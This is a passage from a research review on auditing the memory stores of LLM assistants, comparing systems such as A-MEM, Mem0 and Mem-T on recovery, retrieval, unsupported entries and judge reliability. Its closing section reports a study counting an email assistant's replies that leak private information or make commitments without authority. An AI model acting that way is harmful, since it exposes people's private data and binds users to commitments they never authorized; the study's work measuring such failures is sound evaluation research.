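|---|---|---|---|---|
| No store | 0 | 0 | 0.000 | n/a |
| Verbatim turns | 155 | 686 | 0.624 | 0.503 |
| A-MEM | 109 | 429 | 0.611 | 0.540 |
| Mem0 | 204 | 205 | 0.613 | 0.473 |
| Mem-T | 471 | 1,015 | 0.130 | 0.465 |

The three systems other than Mem-T scored nearly the same when the reader had the full store. Limiting the reader to five search results lowered the score by 0.07 for A-MEM, 0.12 for the verbatim store and 0.14 for Mem0, which put A-MEM ahead of the verbatim store. The number of facts graded at least 0.75 fell from 950 to 769 for A-MEM, from 982 to 682 for the verbatim store, and from 961 to 628 for Mem0.

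The user who knows the local roads shows how this happens. With any of the three full stores, the reader found evidence of route planning around the user's town and scored 0.75. With five search results, it answered "unknown" every time. A-MEM's top results were remarks about the wording of messages to customers. The stored text was about particular streets and stops and had little in common with a query about "geographic knowledge".

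Part of the measured gap therefore depends on the query. Ma and colleagues deliberately kept the query abstract and did not study how an assistant should write its queries. A real user would be more likely to ask which stop to make first, and that query might well find the right entries. The researchers also used only $k = 5$ for these scores. The gap would probably shrink with more results, because a large enough $k$ returns the entire store.

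Assistance preferences were the easiest type of fact to recover and past episodes the hardest, both in full stores and through search. For the verbatim store, limiting the reader to five results lowered recovery of preferences only from 0.759 to 0.736, but lowered recovery of episodes from 0.451 to 0.297. This is probably because a user who likes blunt, short replies shows it in nearly every conversation, so almost any five entries contain a clue, while an episode may come up only once.

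Episodes also require the reader to connect an event with what it meant to the user. One hidden fact was a schoolgirl's realisation that asking questions helps more than pretending to understand. While working on a worksheet, she told the assistant that she liked the idea of not having to know the answer yet. The readers of the full stores described worksheet technique and scored 0.25 or less. Ma and colleagues regard this as a failure to abstract from the event to its meaning. But her remark may not reveal the realisation at all, and a store that recorded her exact words would still have scored badly.

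The researchers also tested whether recoverable facts help a model answer later questions. They gave a model the top five entries for each of many new questions and graded how well its 10,000 answers fitted the user. The average grade was 3.88 out of 5 without memory and between 4.10 and 4.13 with the verbatim store, A-MEM or Mem0. The grades followed the same order as the top-5 recovery scores, but the three systems with memory were so close that this is weak evidence for a link between recovery and answer quality.

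### When the reader is at fault

Mem-T scored only 0.130, although its stores were by far the largest. They averaged 471 entries of about 1,015 characters each, or some 478,000 characters before metadata. For most users this was more than the reader could take in, so it answered "unknown". The top-5 score of 0.465 shows that the information was there, because those five entries came from the same store. Ma and colleagues mark the 0.130 as a diagnostic result that should not be compared with the other systems' scores.

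The automatic search for causes did not detect this. It labelled 1,219 of Mem-T's 1,550 facts as memory failures because the users had revealed them and the reader had not recovered them. An auditor should therefore check that the store fits into the reader's context window before interpreting a low score. If it doesn't, one option is to read it in parts and combine the findings.

The verbatim store has a less obvious version of the same problem. It keeps every turn, so the collect step can't lose anything, yet it scored only 0.624. The shortfall must come from facts that users never revealed, from the reader or from the grading. Even so, the procedure counted 481 memory failures for this store. The label evidently includes cases where the reader overlooked the evidence or described it differently from the hidden phrase, as well as cases where the store lacks it.

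This comparison also suggests that A-MEM and Mem0 lost very little of what users revealed when writing it to memory. Their full-store scores are within 0.013 of the verbatim store's, although the comparison is approximate because the assistant's use of its memory made the conversations differ slightly between settings. A-MEM's rewritten notes were easier to search, which supports the researchers' view that systems should turn conversations into compact statements about the user.

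### How far to trust the scores

People checked some of the automatic decisions. They found the simulated user's satisfaction reasonable in 48 of 50 conversations, and agreed with the exact cause assigned to a failure in 90 of 120 cases. On the simpler question of whether the user had revealed the fact, they agreed with the model in 71 of 86 cases, or 82.6 per cent. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

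$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.826 - 0.549}{1 - 0.549} \approx 0.61$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both sides had given their answers at random in the same proportions. A value of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.61 is decent but leaves plenty of room for error. The model also tended to be generous. Of the 28 facts it considered revealed, people confirmed 22. Applying that rate to the full results lowers the share of facts that were either recovered or revealed from about 94 to 87 per cent.

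The recovery grades had no comparable human check, but the researchers repeated the grading with four other judge models. The two from OpenAI gave almost the same scores, while the two from Anthropic were stricter, lowering A-MEM's top-5 score from 0.540 to 0.473 and 0.486. With all four judges, the verbatim store still scored highest for full-store reads and A-MEM for top-5 retrieval, and the order changed only between scores less than 0.03 apart. Rewording the grading instructions left at least 82 per cent of the individual grades unchanged. The judges agreed less about what caused the failures. One attributed 83 per cent of them to memory, while another attributed 69 per cent to memory and more often blamed the assistant for never raising the subject.

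All these checks reused the same reconstructions, so they can't show whether another reader would have found more in the stores. This matters because a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, did almost everything else in the experiment. It wrote the hidden facts and the tasks, played the users and the assistant, and read the stores. A fact phrased in the model's typical way may be easier for the same model to recognise later.

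A reader's grade can also depend on wording. For the user who wanted firm correction, one reader wrote "high pushback tolerance, wants tighter revisions" and scored 0, while another described the same behaviour as "low pushback tolerance" and scored 0.75. "Pushback tolerance" could mean either accepting criticism or putting up with bad answers.

The choice of users and facts limits how far the results apply. The users are all based in the United States, and the procedure selects facts on which a user has a distinctive position. Ma and colleagues say this selection makes the absolute scores upper bounds on what a random choice of possible facts would give. Real people may also be more guarded than these users or change their minds more often. The ranking of systems is more useful than the figure of about 0.6, but the differences between full-store scores are too small to matter.

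### Comparing a store with the best possible one

None of the stores in the user-state audit had a size limit. A limit makes some omissions unavoidable, so it would be unfair to penalize a system for every missing fact. Bhargava and Barrento therefore calculate the best store that would fit within the limit and compare the actual store with it.

Their method starts with a fixed list of possible entries, each with a length in words. Every entry covers certain pieces of evidence that future questions will need, and each piece has a weight. Suppose Dana's store has room for 15 words, and the possible entries come from two conversations, one about her move and one about her allergy:

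| Possible entry | Words | Evidence covered | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana lives at 9 Harbour Street, Bristol. | 7 | Current address | 3 |
| Dana moved from Leeds to 9 Harbour Street, Bristol. | 9 | Current address, and that Leeds is out of date | 5 |
| Dana is allergic to penicillin. | 5 | Allergy | 4 |
| Dana's full message about her allergy | 14 | Allergy, and when she discovered it | 5 |

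The method normally allows one entry per conversation. The best choice is the sentence about the move with the short sentence about the allergy, which takes 14 words and has a value of 9. A system that kept the full allergy message would have no room for either address. Its value would be 5, or 56 per cent of the maximum. In general, the value of a store $X$ and its score are

$$F(X) = \sum_r w_r \min\!\Big(1, \sum_{u \in X} a_{ur}\Big), \qquad \rho(X) = \frac{F(X)}{\max F}$$

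where $w_r$ is the weight of evidence $r$, $a_{ur}$ is how well entry $u$ covers it, and the maximum is over all stores that fit the limit. The cap at 1 means that storing a fact twice earns nothing extra. Bhargava and Barrento find the maximum with a search that skips any group of combinations that can't beat the best one found so far. A separate optimisation program gave the same maximum in all 1,200 test cases.

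In artificial histories, a store without entries that mark old facts as outdated could reach at most 52 per cent of the full maximum under a tight limit and 82 per cent under a looser one. This supports keeping the sentence about Dana's move rather than just her new address.

The researchers then scored stores from real memory systems on 87 examples drawn from LongMemEval, with a limit of 100 words. Because a system may write something useful that isn't on the original list, they added each system's entries to the list before calculating the maximum. They cut each store down to the limit in two ways, once with a rule for picking important entries and once by picking the best entries using the hidden evidence labels. Mem0 scored 0.427 with the rule and 0.886 with the labels, so its stores contained good material that the rule left out. Letta scored 0.734 with the rule and 0.765 with the labels.

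Bhargava and Barrento conclude that choosing what to keep is Mem0's bottleneck. But Mem0 wasn't running with a 100-word limit. They cut its store down using their own rule, so the low figure reflects that rule as much as Mem0.

A-MEM's full notes scored zero because none were short enough to fit; the shortest note in a store averaged 1,768 words. A version with only the notes' metadata scored 0.180. In the user-state audit, A-MEM's entries averaged 429 characters of content, and A-MEM had the best top-5 score. The two results are compatible, but they show how much the scores depend on what goes into a note and what the auditor counts towards its length.

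Two people who knew the project labelled which entries covered which evidence, and they agreed closely ($\kappa = 0.83$). A Gemini model's labels matched theirs about as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5's labels matched less well but ranked the methods in the same order. The sample is small, however, and excludes 13 examples where the evidence a question needed was unclear. It also uses only the conversations that contain the answer, so the systems had less irrelevant material to handle than in a real history.

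### Losses in writing and in retrieval

Yu, Lin and Wu (2026), in *WhenLoss*, limit the store's size and measure how many questions a model can answer from it. They use all 500 LongMemEval questions, whose histories average about 121,000 tokens (pieces of words) over about 50 sessions. The store can hold 5,000 tokens, about 4 per cent of the average history.

The benchmark marks the turns that contain the answer to each question, and Yu and colleagues call these turns gold evidence. The same reader answers each question from the gold evidence alone, from the complete store, and from the entries that the search returns. The drop in accuracy from the gold evidence to the complete store is the loss in writing to the store, and the drop from the complete store to the returned entries is the loss in retrieval. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* splits the shortfall similarly,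 but instead of the complete store it gives the reader only the stored items that contain the answer.

An answer counts as correct if it contains the expected text. For comparison, the reader model is also tested with only the last 32,000 tokens of the history and no memory system. Three reader models answered an average of 53 per cent of questions correctly with the gold evidence and 18 per cent with the shortened history.

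| How the system fills the store | Complete store | Retrieved entries | Lost in writing | Lost in retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the newest text verbatim | 22% | 18% | 31 points | 4 points |
| Selects sentences by simple rules | 26% | 22% | 27 points | 4 points |
| Summarises with a model | 44% | 38% | 9 points | 6 points |
| Predicts future questions | 49% | 42% | 4 points | 7 points |

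The last row shows the researchers' own method, in which a model writes five questions that someone might later ask about a session, then keeps the passages that would answer them. Ordinary summaries tended to preserve topics but lose details. In one example, a user said they had dropped an advanced Python course, but the summary recorded that they were taking programming courses.

The size limit explains much of the apparent conflict between this result and the user-state audit, where retrieval caused most of the measurable loss. Yu and colleagues found that the summaries lost 21 points in writing and 5 in retrieval with a 2,000-token store, but 2 in writing and 8 in retrieval with a 20,000-token store. With enough space, the main loss moves from writing to retrieval, and the systems in the user-state audit had no limit. An auditor should therefore test a system with its store at the size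 it will have in use.

The researchers tested the measure by deliberately damaging the summary system. As expected, deleting a quarter or half of its entries increased the writing loss, and replacing good search results with poor ones increased the retrieval loss.

Yu and colleagues also searched the stores directly for the gold evidence, without using a reader to answer questions. They counted how many of the names, dates and numbers in the correct answers appeared word for word. The complete stores contained 70 per cent of them with the question-predicting method and 55 per cent with ordinary summaries. With the question-predicting method, the retrieved entries contained 60 per cent.

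By this count the method loses three times as much in writing as in retrieval, whereas the answer scores show slightly more loss in retrieval. The word-for-word search misses a date written in another format. The reader behind the answer scores gets only 53 per cent right even with perfect evidence, so a detail missing from the store doesn't lower the score if the reader would have failed anyway.

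That 47-point shortfall arises after the evidence has reached the model. Some experiments that question the assistant find the main failure at this stage. *MemTrace* (2026), for example, asks a system about the same facts at eight points in a growing history.

### Entries that the history does not support

All of these measurements detect omissions, so none would reliably catch the false entry about Dana's job search. A store could contain every true fact about her, earn a perfect recovery score, and also contain a dozen false entries. To find those, an auditor has to check each entry for support in the conversations. An audit needs both kinds of check, because the second would miss the omission of Dana's diet and would pass even an empty store.

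Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, carry out this check with a method called DerivAudit. They took 400 entries that models had written from the conversations in two benchmarks, LoCoMo and HaluMem-Medium. Each entry cites its source passages. Liu and Zhao judged every entry twice, first against the cited passages and then with up to 12 more that a keyword search found in the conversation history that preceded the entry.

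An entry counts as supported only if the evidence backs every part of its meaning. "Dana moved to Bristol because of a new job" needs evidence of the move, the new job, and that the job caused the move. Two model instances judged each part independently, and a third settled disagreements without knowing which instance had made which judgment.

The citations alone failed to support 42.5 per cent of the LoCoMo entries and 51 per cent of the HaluMem entries. The wider history supplied the missing support for about 60 per cent of these, leaving between 17 and 21 per cent of all entries unsupported. Many of the alarms from a provenance check limited to an entry's citations would therefore be false, though a substantial number would be right.

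Citations can also make a false entry look sound. In one conversation, Tim was learning the violin and had been playing the piano again for about four months. The entry said he had been learning the violin for about four months, and it passed the check against its citations. In another history, a woman hoped to set up a sports academy, but the entry said she was actively building one. The words in both entries mostly come from the conversations, so a search for key terms would not expose the errors.

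Human reviewers checked a sample of the judgements and agreed with the models 96 per cent of the time. The search could still have missed a passage that supported an entry, and Liu and Zhao left nine of the 400 undecided. The rate of unsupported entries also depends on the models that wrote them and on the conversations, so it may differ in real accounts.

Automatic checks before saving did not keep out most unsupported entries. Liu and Zhao asked three open models to decide which of the 391 remaining entries a system should save. The models accepted between 59 and 90 per cent of the 78 unsupported entries, depending on the model and the evidence it saw. Giving the models more history helped them keep valid entries with incomplete citations, but two of the three then accepted more unsupported ones.

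In a controlled test, the model Qwen accepted 88 per cent of false entries when they wrongly combined plausible facts from the history. It accepted 10 per cent when irrelevant text of the same length replaced those facts in the history. More detailed checking made some models reject valid entries. When Liu and Zhao added four true statements to the list of things to verify, Gemma's acceptance of valid entries fell from 93 to 3 per cent, although the entries had not changed. An auditor who uses a judge model to look for unsupported entries should first test it on entries known to be true and entries known to be false.

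Entries can also become less accurate after the system saves them. Liu and Zhao had models repeatedly rewrite and merge stored entries, and tracked whether the timing of events stayed the same. The share of entries with altered timing rose from 8 per cent at first extraction to 70 per cent by the fourth round for Gemma, and from 7 to 91 per cent for Qwen. Changes to whether an event was planned, uncertain or completed were even more common. The set of entries and the writing settings also varied between rounds, so rewriting may not account for the whole increase.

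## Experiments that question a fixed copy

An assistant's answer depends on the memory store, the question, the search and the model that writes the answer. Researchers can build the store once, hold it fixed, and ask the same questions each time while changing only the search or the model. They score either the entries that the search returns or the answers, and can attribute any consistent difference to that change. Some systems modify the store when they read it, but researchers can still keep it constant by working on a copy and resetting the copy between questions.

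### What an answer proves

A correct answer is weak evidence of storage if it was easy to guess. Suppose an auditor thinks a fact about Dana is as likely to be in the store as not. Suppose also that the assistant answers correctly 80 per cent of the time when the fact is there, and with probability $g$ when it isn't, by guessing or from general knowledge. After a correct answer,

$$P(\text{stored} \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{0.8}{0.8 + g}$$

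A coin toss would answer "Does anyone in my household have an allergy?" correctly half the time ($g = 0.5$), so a correct answer raises the probability only from 50 to 62 per cent. For "What date is my dentist appointment?", $g$ is about 1 in 365, so a correct answer raises the probability above 99 per cent. Auditors should therefore ask for specific values where they can.

A wrong answer is much weaker evidence that an entry isn't stored than a right answer is that it is. If the assistant gives the wrong date, there is still a 17 per cent chance that the entry is in the store. If the search is worse, and the assistant answers correctly only 40 per cent of the time when the entry is there, that chance rises to 38 per cent.

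Several controls help to tell these cases apart:

| Control | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Ask the same question with no store | Answers that come from guessing or general knowledge |
| Ask about something the user never mentioned | Invented answers |
| Give the model the exact evidence | Questions that the model can't answer even with the facts in front of it |
| Replace the search with a perfect one over the same store | Entries that exist but that the normal search misses |

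Controls also need careful scoring. *IFCMemoryBench* (Du, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) ran a no-memory control on 143 tasks about building projects. The judge model rated the stated facts as compatible with the correct answer in 22 per cent of cases, but no answer was correct, complete and relevant. An auditor who checked only for factual errors would have credited the compatible answers to a memory store, although there was none.

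The wording of the control also matters. Yuan and colleagues say that their runs with and without memory share a prompt template, but the prompts they print differ. The model with memory is told to try its best even if the entries are insufficient, while the model without memory may decline with a ready-made sentence. The option to decline probably makes the model guess less often, so the control would understate how many questions it can answer by guessing.

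### Asking about one fact in several ways

*MemTrace* tests the same fact with repeated questions under different conditions. Its 20 users come from HaluMem-Medium, one of the benchmarks that Liu and Zhao used to check entries for support. The researchers drew 635 facts about these users from the conversations and added 200 items for questions that have no answer in the history or that contain a false premise. This produced 15,422 questions and, across 13 configurations, about 200,000 graded answers.

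Three of the configurations are language models that read the whole conversation history in their prompt. Four search the history directly, and six are memory systems, including Mem0, A-MEM and Mem-T. All the configurations except the first three pass what they retrieve to GPT-4o-mini, which writes the answer.

The researchers stop each history at eight checkpoints. At each one, the system has only the sessions up to that point, and the questions cover only facts that have already come up. For Dana's address, the questions would be "Where do I live now?", "Where did I live in April?" and "How has my address changed?" This table compares average accuracy at the first two checkpoints with accuracy at the last two, in per cent:

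| Configuration | Current state | Earlier state | How it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, reading the whole history | 69 → 33 | 66 → 44 | 49 → 7 |
| HippoRAG-v2, searching a graph of the history | 70 → 45 | 68 → 51 | 33 → 13 |
| Mem-T | 59 → 40 | 60 → 47 | 47 → 20 |
| A-MEM | 55 → 42 | 48 → 39 | 16 → 11 |
| Mem0 | 50 → 32 | 38 → 30 | 10 → 8 |

Every system got worse as the history grew, and questions about change were the hardest throughout. At the end, HippoRAG-v2 did best on questions about current and earlier states, and Mem-T did best on questions about change. Mem0 lost only about two points on questions about change because it could hardly answer them at the start.

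The drops that *MemTrace* presents as the effect of a memory's age also reflect other differences between checkpoints. Late checkpoints include recent facts as well as old ones, and each question must be answered amid more irrelevant material. Some facts have also changed by then, which probably makes their histories harder to describe. Isolating the effect of age would require comparing old and new facts at the same checkpoint.

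When asked about something the user had never mentioned, Mem0 declined to answer 99 per cent of the time and A-MEM 97 per cent. But when a question contained a false premise, such as "Which courier delivers to my flat in Leeds?" after Dana's move, Mem0 corrected it only 15 per cent of the time and A-MEM 20 per cent. Both systems mostly declined to answer these questions too. An auditor who used only the questions about unmentioned facts would therefore think Mem0 the most reliable system, and would miss that it also declined questions it could have corrected.

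### The dispute over where memory fails

*MemTrace* concludes that the main problem is using evidence rather than finding it. To test this, the researchers ran a simple embedding search over the original sessions for 300 questions. The search found the session containing the evidence for 279 questions and missed it for 21. The system had answered 220 of those 279 questions incorrectly. Comparing these 220 with the 21 misses gives the paper's headline finding that evidence was retrievable about ten times more often than it was missing.

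Yuan and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They combined three ways of writing the store (verbatim chunks, extracted facts and session summaries) with three ways of searching it, and tested each of the nine combinations on 1,540 LoCoMo questions. What they call retrieval failures affected 11 to 46 per cent of questions, while utilisation failures affected only 4 to 8 per cent. By these figures, retrieval accounts for 61 to 91 per cent of the errors, depending on the combination.

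Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Yuan and colleagues examine what reached the model, so their retrieval failures include facts the system never stored. *MemTrace* checks whether a separate search could find the right session in the original conversations. That test is the same for every system, which is why all 13 have the same 279 "reached" questions. It doesn't show whether Mem0, for example, stored or found the fact.

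The labels can differ widely from those of *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, which replaces one stage at a time with a perfect version. Dana's store is an example, if we assume that a separate search of her conversations would always find the right one.

| What went wrong | By what reached the model | By a separate search of the conversations | By replacing one stage at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system never stored that Dana eats no meat | Retrieval failure | Reached but unsolved | Write error |
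| The store has the Bristol address, but the search returns only Leeds | Retrieval failure | Reached but unsolved | Read error |
| The model receives the Bristol entry and still answers Leeds | Utilisation failure | Reached but unsolved | Utilisation error |

All three errors would add to *MemTrace*'s count of unused evidence. Only the last is a failure to use something that the model received.

In *MemTrace*, the researchers also gave the model the exact evidence for the questions it had reached but not solved, and it answered 80 to 84 per cent of them correctly, depending on which system's failures they tested. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* counts an error as a utilisation error only if it remains when the model can see the evidence. By that standard, only 16 to 20 per cent of these failures would be utilisation errors, and the rest would have arisen in writing or searching.

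This probably goes too far the other way. The exact evidence is cleaner than anything a real search returns, so a model can pass even if it would pick the wrong entry out of ten. The models that read the whole history still got 80 to 83 per cent of the 279 questions wrong, and neither a write path nor search could have caused those errors because these models used neither. *MemTrace*'s conclusion holds for them, but its test doesn't show where the failure occurs in memory systems that select what to store.

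The most informative results in the study by Yuan and colleagues are those for verbatim chunks, because nothing is missing from those stores. Their retrieval failures, 11 per cent with the best search and 35 per cent with keyword search, must therefore come mainly from the search. Extracted facts had 4 to 11 percentage points more retrieval failures under the same three searches. This difference roughly indicates how much extraction lost, though some extracted facts may have been harder to find.

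Yuan and colleagues claim that how the store was written changed accuracy by only 3 to 8 points. Their results show a larger effect with keyword search, where summaries scored 62.7 per cent and extracted facts 49.4. Still, the choice of search method mattered more overall. Average accuracy was 57 per cent with keywords, 73 with embeddings, and 77 when a model reranked the combined results of both.

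The tasks also differ. Many questions in *MemTrace* are about change, and to answer them the model needs several entries in the right order. *MemTrace* also uses an older answering model than the GPT-5-mini used by Yuan and colleagues. Their rule for utilisation failures is crude for questions about change, because it applies as soon as one relevant entry reaches the model, even if the answer requires two.

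A tight size limit can also move the main loss from retrieval to writing, as the full-store studies found. Where memory fails therefore depends on the space available and the type of question. With plenty of space and questions about single facts, search is the most likely cause of failure, while questions about change demand more of the model.

*Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* reports a manual check of 105 wrong answers about where a fact had come from. In 48 of them, the retrieved text named the source but the model missed it, and every system made 6 to 9 of these errors. In the other 57, the retrieved text did not name the source, and the count ranged from 1 for Cognee to 20 for Mem0. The researchers call these 57 errors storage losses, but they judged by the retrieved text, so some of the sources may have been in the store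 and not retrieved.

### The questioner is part of the instrument

Du and colleagues tested what happens when a different model questions the same store. In their tasks, an assistant has to combine a digital model of a building with things the user said in earlier chats. It might take the volume of the walls from the building model, for example, and an emission factor from memory, to work out how much carbon the walls account for. The assistant decides for itself how often to search its memory and what to search for. What it sees of a store $M$ is therefore the union of the results of all its $n$ searches:

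$$R = \bigcup_{j=1}^{n} \text{search}(q_j, M)$$

With Grok-4.3 as the assistant, Mem0 scored highest, with 32.4 per cent of tasks answered correctly. A text file with citations to the original messages scored 24.5 per cent, and Graphiti, a graph-based system, scored 21.0 per cent. The researchers then had Gemini-3.5-Flash answer the same 143 tasks from the same stored memory. All three scores rose, and the text file overtook Mem0.

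The main reason appears to be that Gemini searched more, averaging 8.1 searches of Mem0 per task to Grok's 1.7. In Dana's store, with $k = 1$, a single search for "address" returns Leeds. An assistant that also searched for "moved house" would probably find Bristol as well. With Grok, Mem0's results were on the right subject in 90 per cent of tasks but covered the key facts in only 49 per cent, which left much for further searches to find.

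The gains were statistically clear for Mem0 and the text file, but not for Graphiti. The change in ranking is less certain, because the confidence intervals for Mem0 and the text file already overlapped when Grok made the queries. Grok also served as the judge for both models. Any bias towards its own answers would have worked against Gemini, so such bias can't explain the improvement.

*Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs* is a partial counterexample. Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3-32B answered questions from the same stored memories of six systems, and the ranking of the systems barely changed. The only two that swapped places had been too close to separate. However, the models only read memories that the systems supplied, whereas Du and colleagues let the assistant run its own searches, which gives the choice of model more influence. Even with the models only reading, A-MEM's lead over Mem0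 shrank from 47 points with Gemini to 31 with Qwen.

Switching the answering model could also change how a memory system appeared to behave. In *MemTrace*, Mem0 corrected 15 per cent of false premises when GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and 60 per cent when Gemini-3-Flash did. With the same switch, HippoRAG-v2 fell from 80 to 70 per cent. Changing the prompt instead lowered HippoRAG-v2's score from 80 to 34 per cent, because the model declined to answer far more often.

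A score such as "Mem0 recalls 32 per cent" therefore depends on the questioning model, its prompt and its freedom to search, as well as on the store. An auditor comparing stores should use at least two questioning models and report how often each one searched. When tracking one store over time, the auditor should keep the same model, because a model upgrade could look like an improvement in the store.

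### Scoring the search alone

One way to reduce the influence of the answering model is to score the returned entries before it sees them. Flynt (2026), in *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Evaluation of LLM Memory Retrieval*, does this with a benchmark called PrecisionMemBench. It has 89 cases and a main store of only 35 entries, and each case specifies which entries a search must return or leave out. The main measures are

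$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{wanted entries returned}}{\text{all entries returned}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{wanted entries returned}}{\text{all wanted entries}}$$

If Dana's assistant needed only the Bristol entry and the search returned all six, recall would be 1 and precision 1/6. A plain embedding search in the benchmark showed the same pattern, with perfect recall and a precision of 0.09. Precision was 0.09 with all three embedding models Flynt tried, including one that represents each text with more than five times as many numbers as the smallest.

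In one case, Mem0's store contained two records, one of how a login service depended on the Redis database and one about Redis itself. A query about the service's dependencies returned the first record and 17 unwanted entries, but not the second record. A more specific query returned both records, along with 16 unwanted entries. An auditor who had sent only the first query could have concluded that the record about Redis was missing from the store.

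The precision scores need cautious reading because a search that always returns ten entries can't score above 0.1 when only one is relevant, however well it ranks them. Low precision also doesn't mean the answers would be wrong, since a model may ignore the extra entries.

Yuan and colleagues found a correlation of $r = 0.98$ between precision and accuracy across their nine combinations, but they always returned five entries. Precision could therefore rise only if more of the five were relevant. The correlation may just mean that finding more evidence helps, and it doesn't establish that returning less noise would help too.

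Flynt also developed Tenure, the only system to pass all 89 cases. The benchmark tests for things that Tenure's design handles explicitly, such as abbreviations and keeping projects separate. Flynt invited the makers of the other systems to check their set-ups and request new runs, which makes errors in those set-ups less likely. But these checks can't show whether the 89 cases are a fair sample of what users need.

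### Counting stored facts beside the questions

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* combines questions with a count of what is still in the store. The researchers generate histories of 50 sessions in which facts change and similar facts accumulate, such as the same detail for several people. At ten checkpoints, they read the memory without changing it and ask a fixed set of questions. A program, not a judge model, grades each answer by comparing it with the correct value.

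Because they know which facts remain, the researchers can separate facts that have disappeared from facts that the system still has but no longer answers correctly. These are some of the results with GPT-4o-mini:

| Memory system | Facts gone by the last checkpoint | Fall in accuracy on facts still present |
|---|---|---|
| Search over the verbatim history | 0% | 37 points |
| A-MEM | 0% | 48 points |
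| Mem0 | 10% | 29 points |
| Summary that a model keeps rewriting | 88% | 15 points |

Questions alone would have shown only that all four systems got worse. The count shows that the summary had lost most of its facts, while A-MEM still had everything but needed a better way to find it. The summary's smaller drop means little because it covers only the few facts that survived. However, a count that looks only for values in the text would miss a loss like the one in Dana's penicillin entry.

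With the verbatim history, the model rarely responded that it had no answer. As similar facts accumulated, it increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. The researchers note that they prompted the model for the value alone, which discouraged it from responding that it had no answer. That response might be more common in ordinary use.

The study also varies the model, but the model usually writes the memory as well as answering from it, so these comparisons don't hold the store fixed. In one system, where the model manages its own notes, 76 per cent of the facts had been lost by the end with GPT-4o-mini and 9 per cent with the newer GPT-6-luna. With search over the verbatim history, where the model writes nothing, accuracy fell by 37 points with either model. The newer model couldn't use passages that the search didn't return.

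Direct questions were too easy a test. The researchers also tried requests that depended on the same facts without naming them, such as drafting an email to the user's gym. Accuracy fell across the systems they tested, although the model could usually complete the requests when given the evidence. Most of the failed drafts looked finished but had a placeholder, a missing detail or the wrong value, and only a minority of the replies asked the user for the information. An auditor who asks Dana's assistant "What is my address?" may therefore overestimate how reliably it will fill in a delivery form.

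### Systems that hide their entries

Counting stored facts requires access to them. If a system can export its entries, the benchmark in *MELT* (Lin, 2026) directly scores what the system wrote, updated and forgot. For black-box systems, it has to infer these things from searches and behaviour, which Lin calls inherently weaker evidence.

If a black-box version of Dana's assistant stops mentioning Leeds, it may have deleted the old address, marked it as out of date, or only ranked it below Bristol. The difference matters if Dana wants the address gone, but questioning the assistant can't fully settle which happened, because a future query might bring the entry back.

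Neither of the two systems that Lin tested offers a full export, so their scores for writing rest on the weaker kind of evidence. Lin's team develops one of the systems, ShisaD. On 217 cases about updating, maintaining and recalling memories, ShisaD passed 95.4 per cent and its competitor, Memobase, passed 44.6 per cent. On LoCoMo questions, Memobase scored 42.0 per cent and ShisaD 6.2 per cent. Lin suggests that the entries ShisaD returned suited the benchmark's controlled cases but gave the answering model too little information on LoCoMo. The results are preliminary, and because each test was run only once, the size of these differences is uncertain.

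### Memory held as vectors

Some systems use latent memory, which compresses past interactions into vectors (lists of numbers) instead of storing them as text. These vectors go straight into the model alongside its ordinary input. *FocusMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses latent memory for agents that operate websites by looking at the screen. Its compressor turns the screenshots and actions of an earlier task into a block of eight vectors. An auditor who opened such a block would find no text to read or search.

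Zhang and colleagues test what a block contains using Qwen3-VL-8B, a model whose weights are frozen. The model receives a fixed block without the original screenshots and answers questions about the earlier task. A judge model then grades the answers from 0 to 100, with no information about which version of the compressor made the block.

For 200 completed tasks, blocks from a compressor trained only to help the agent choose its next action scored 54 for general content. Blocks from a compressor with two additional training goals scored 75. One goal was to let the frozen model answer questions about useful decisions and progress. The other was to make its description of the block match its description of the original recording:

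$$L = \sum_j D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_j^{\text{recording}} \,\|\, p_j^{\text{block}}\big)$$

Here $p_j$ is the model's probability distribution over the next piece of text at position $j$ of a description, given either the recording or the block. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

The training therefore rewards blocks that this particular model can describe. This is useful for an auditor but complicates the comparison, because the lower-scoring blocks may have held some of the same information in a form the model had not practiced describing. A detail missing from a description could still be in the block and affect the agent's actions.

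A correct description has the opposite problem, because the model may have guessed it. Someone who knows that a task took place on a shopping site could guess that the agent searched, compared products and checked a price. All four versions in the comparison received a real block, so their scores don't measure how much the model could have guessed. An auditor could find out by repeating the questions with an empty block and with one from a different task. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check on the agent's actions. Removing the memories, or attaching the wrong contents to them, took away most of the benefit, which shows that the agent was using what the blocks contained but not that the model describes them accurately.

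In normal operation, the system produces a different block from the same recording depending on what the agent is doing, and a filter may reject that block. The researchers switched off both features for the test, so the fixed block also isn't quite what the agent normally uses. An auditor who wanted to know what had influenced a particular action would need to save the block from that step.

A text entry, by contrast, lets the auditor read the exact words the model received, and several people or models can check the interpretation. *FocusMem* keeps the original recordings of completed tasks, so an auditor could at least compare a description with its source. If a system kept only the vectors, the auditor would have to rely on the model's description and on controls such as the empty block.

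## Experiments that compare runs with and without memory

Dana's store contains a false entry about a job search. An auditor would find it by reading the full store, and asking "Am I looking for a job?" would show that the assistant can retrieve it. The auditor needs to compare the assistant's answers with the no-memory baseline to learn whether the store changes the advice Dana gets about a free week.

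Yuan and colleagues used such paired comparisons to study accuracy. Other researchers use them to look for harm, unwanted personalisation and political slant.

### Why a rising count can mislead

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues gave an email assistant 1,867 messages, dated January 2000 to August 2001, from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They counted violations, which are replies that leak private information, make commitments without authority, or are otherwise unsafe.

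The total rose steeply for the assistant with memory, but it also rose for one with no memory. Over those months, Enron was nearing collapse, the volume of email surged, and the subjects became more sensitive. Someone who had watched only the assistant with memory might have attributed the whole increase to memory, when part of it came from the emails.

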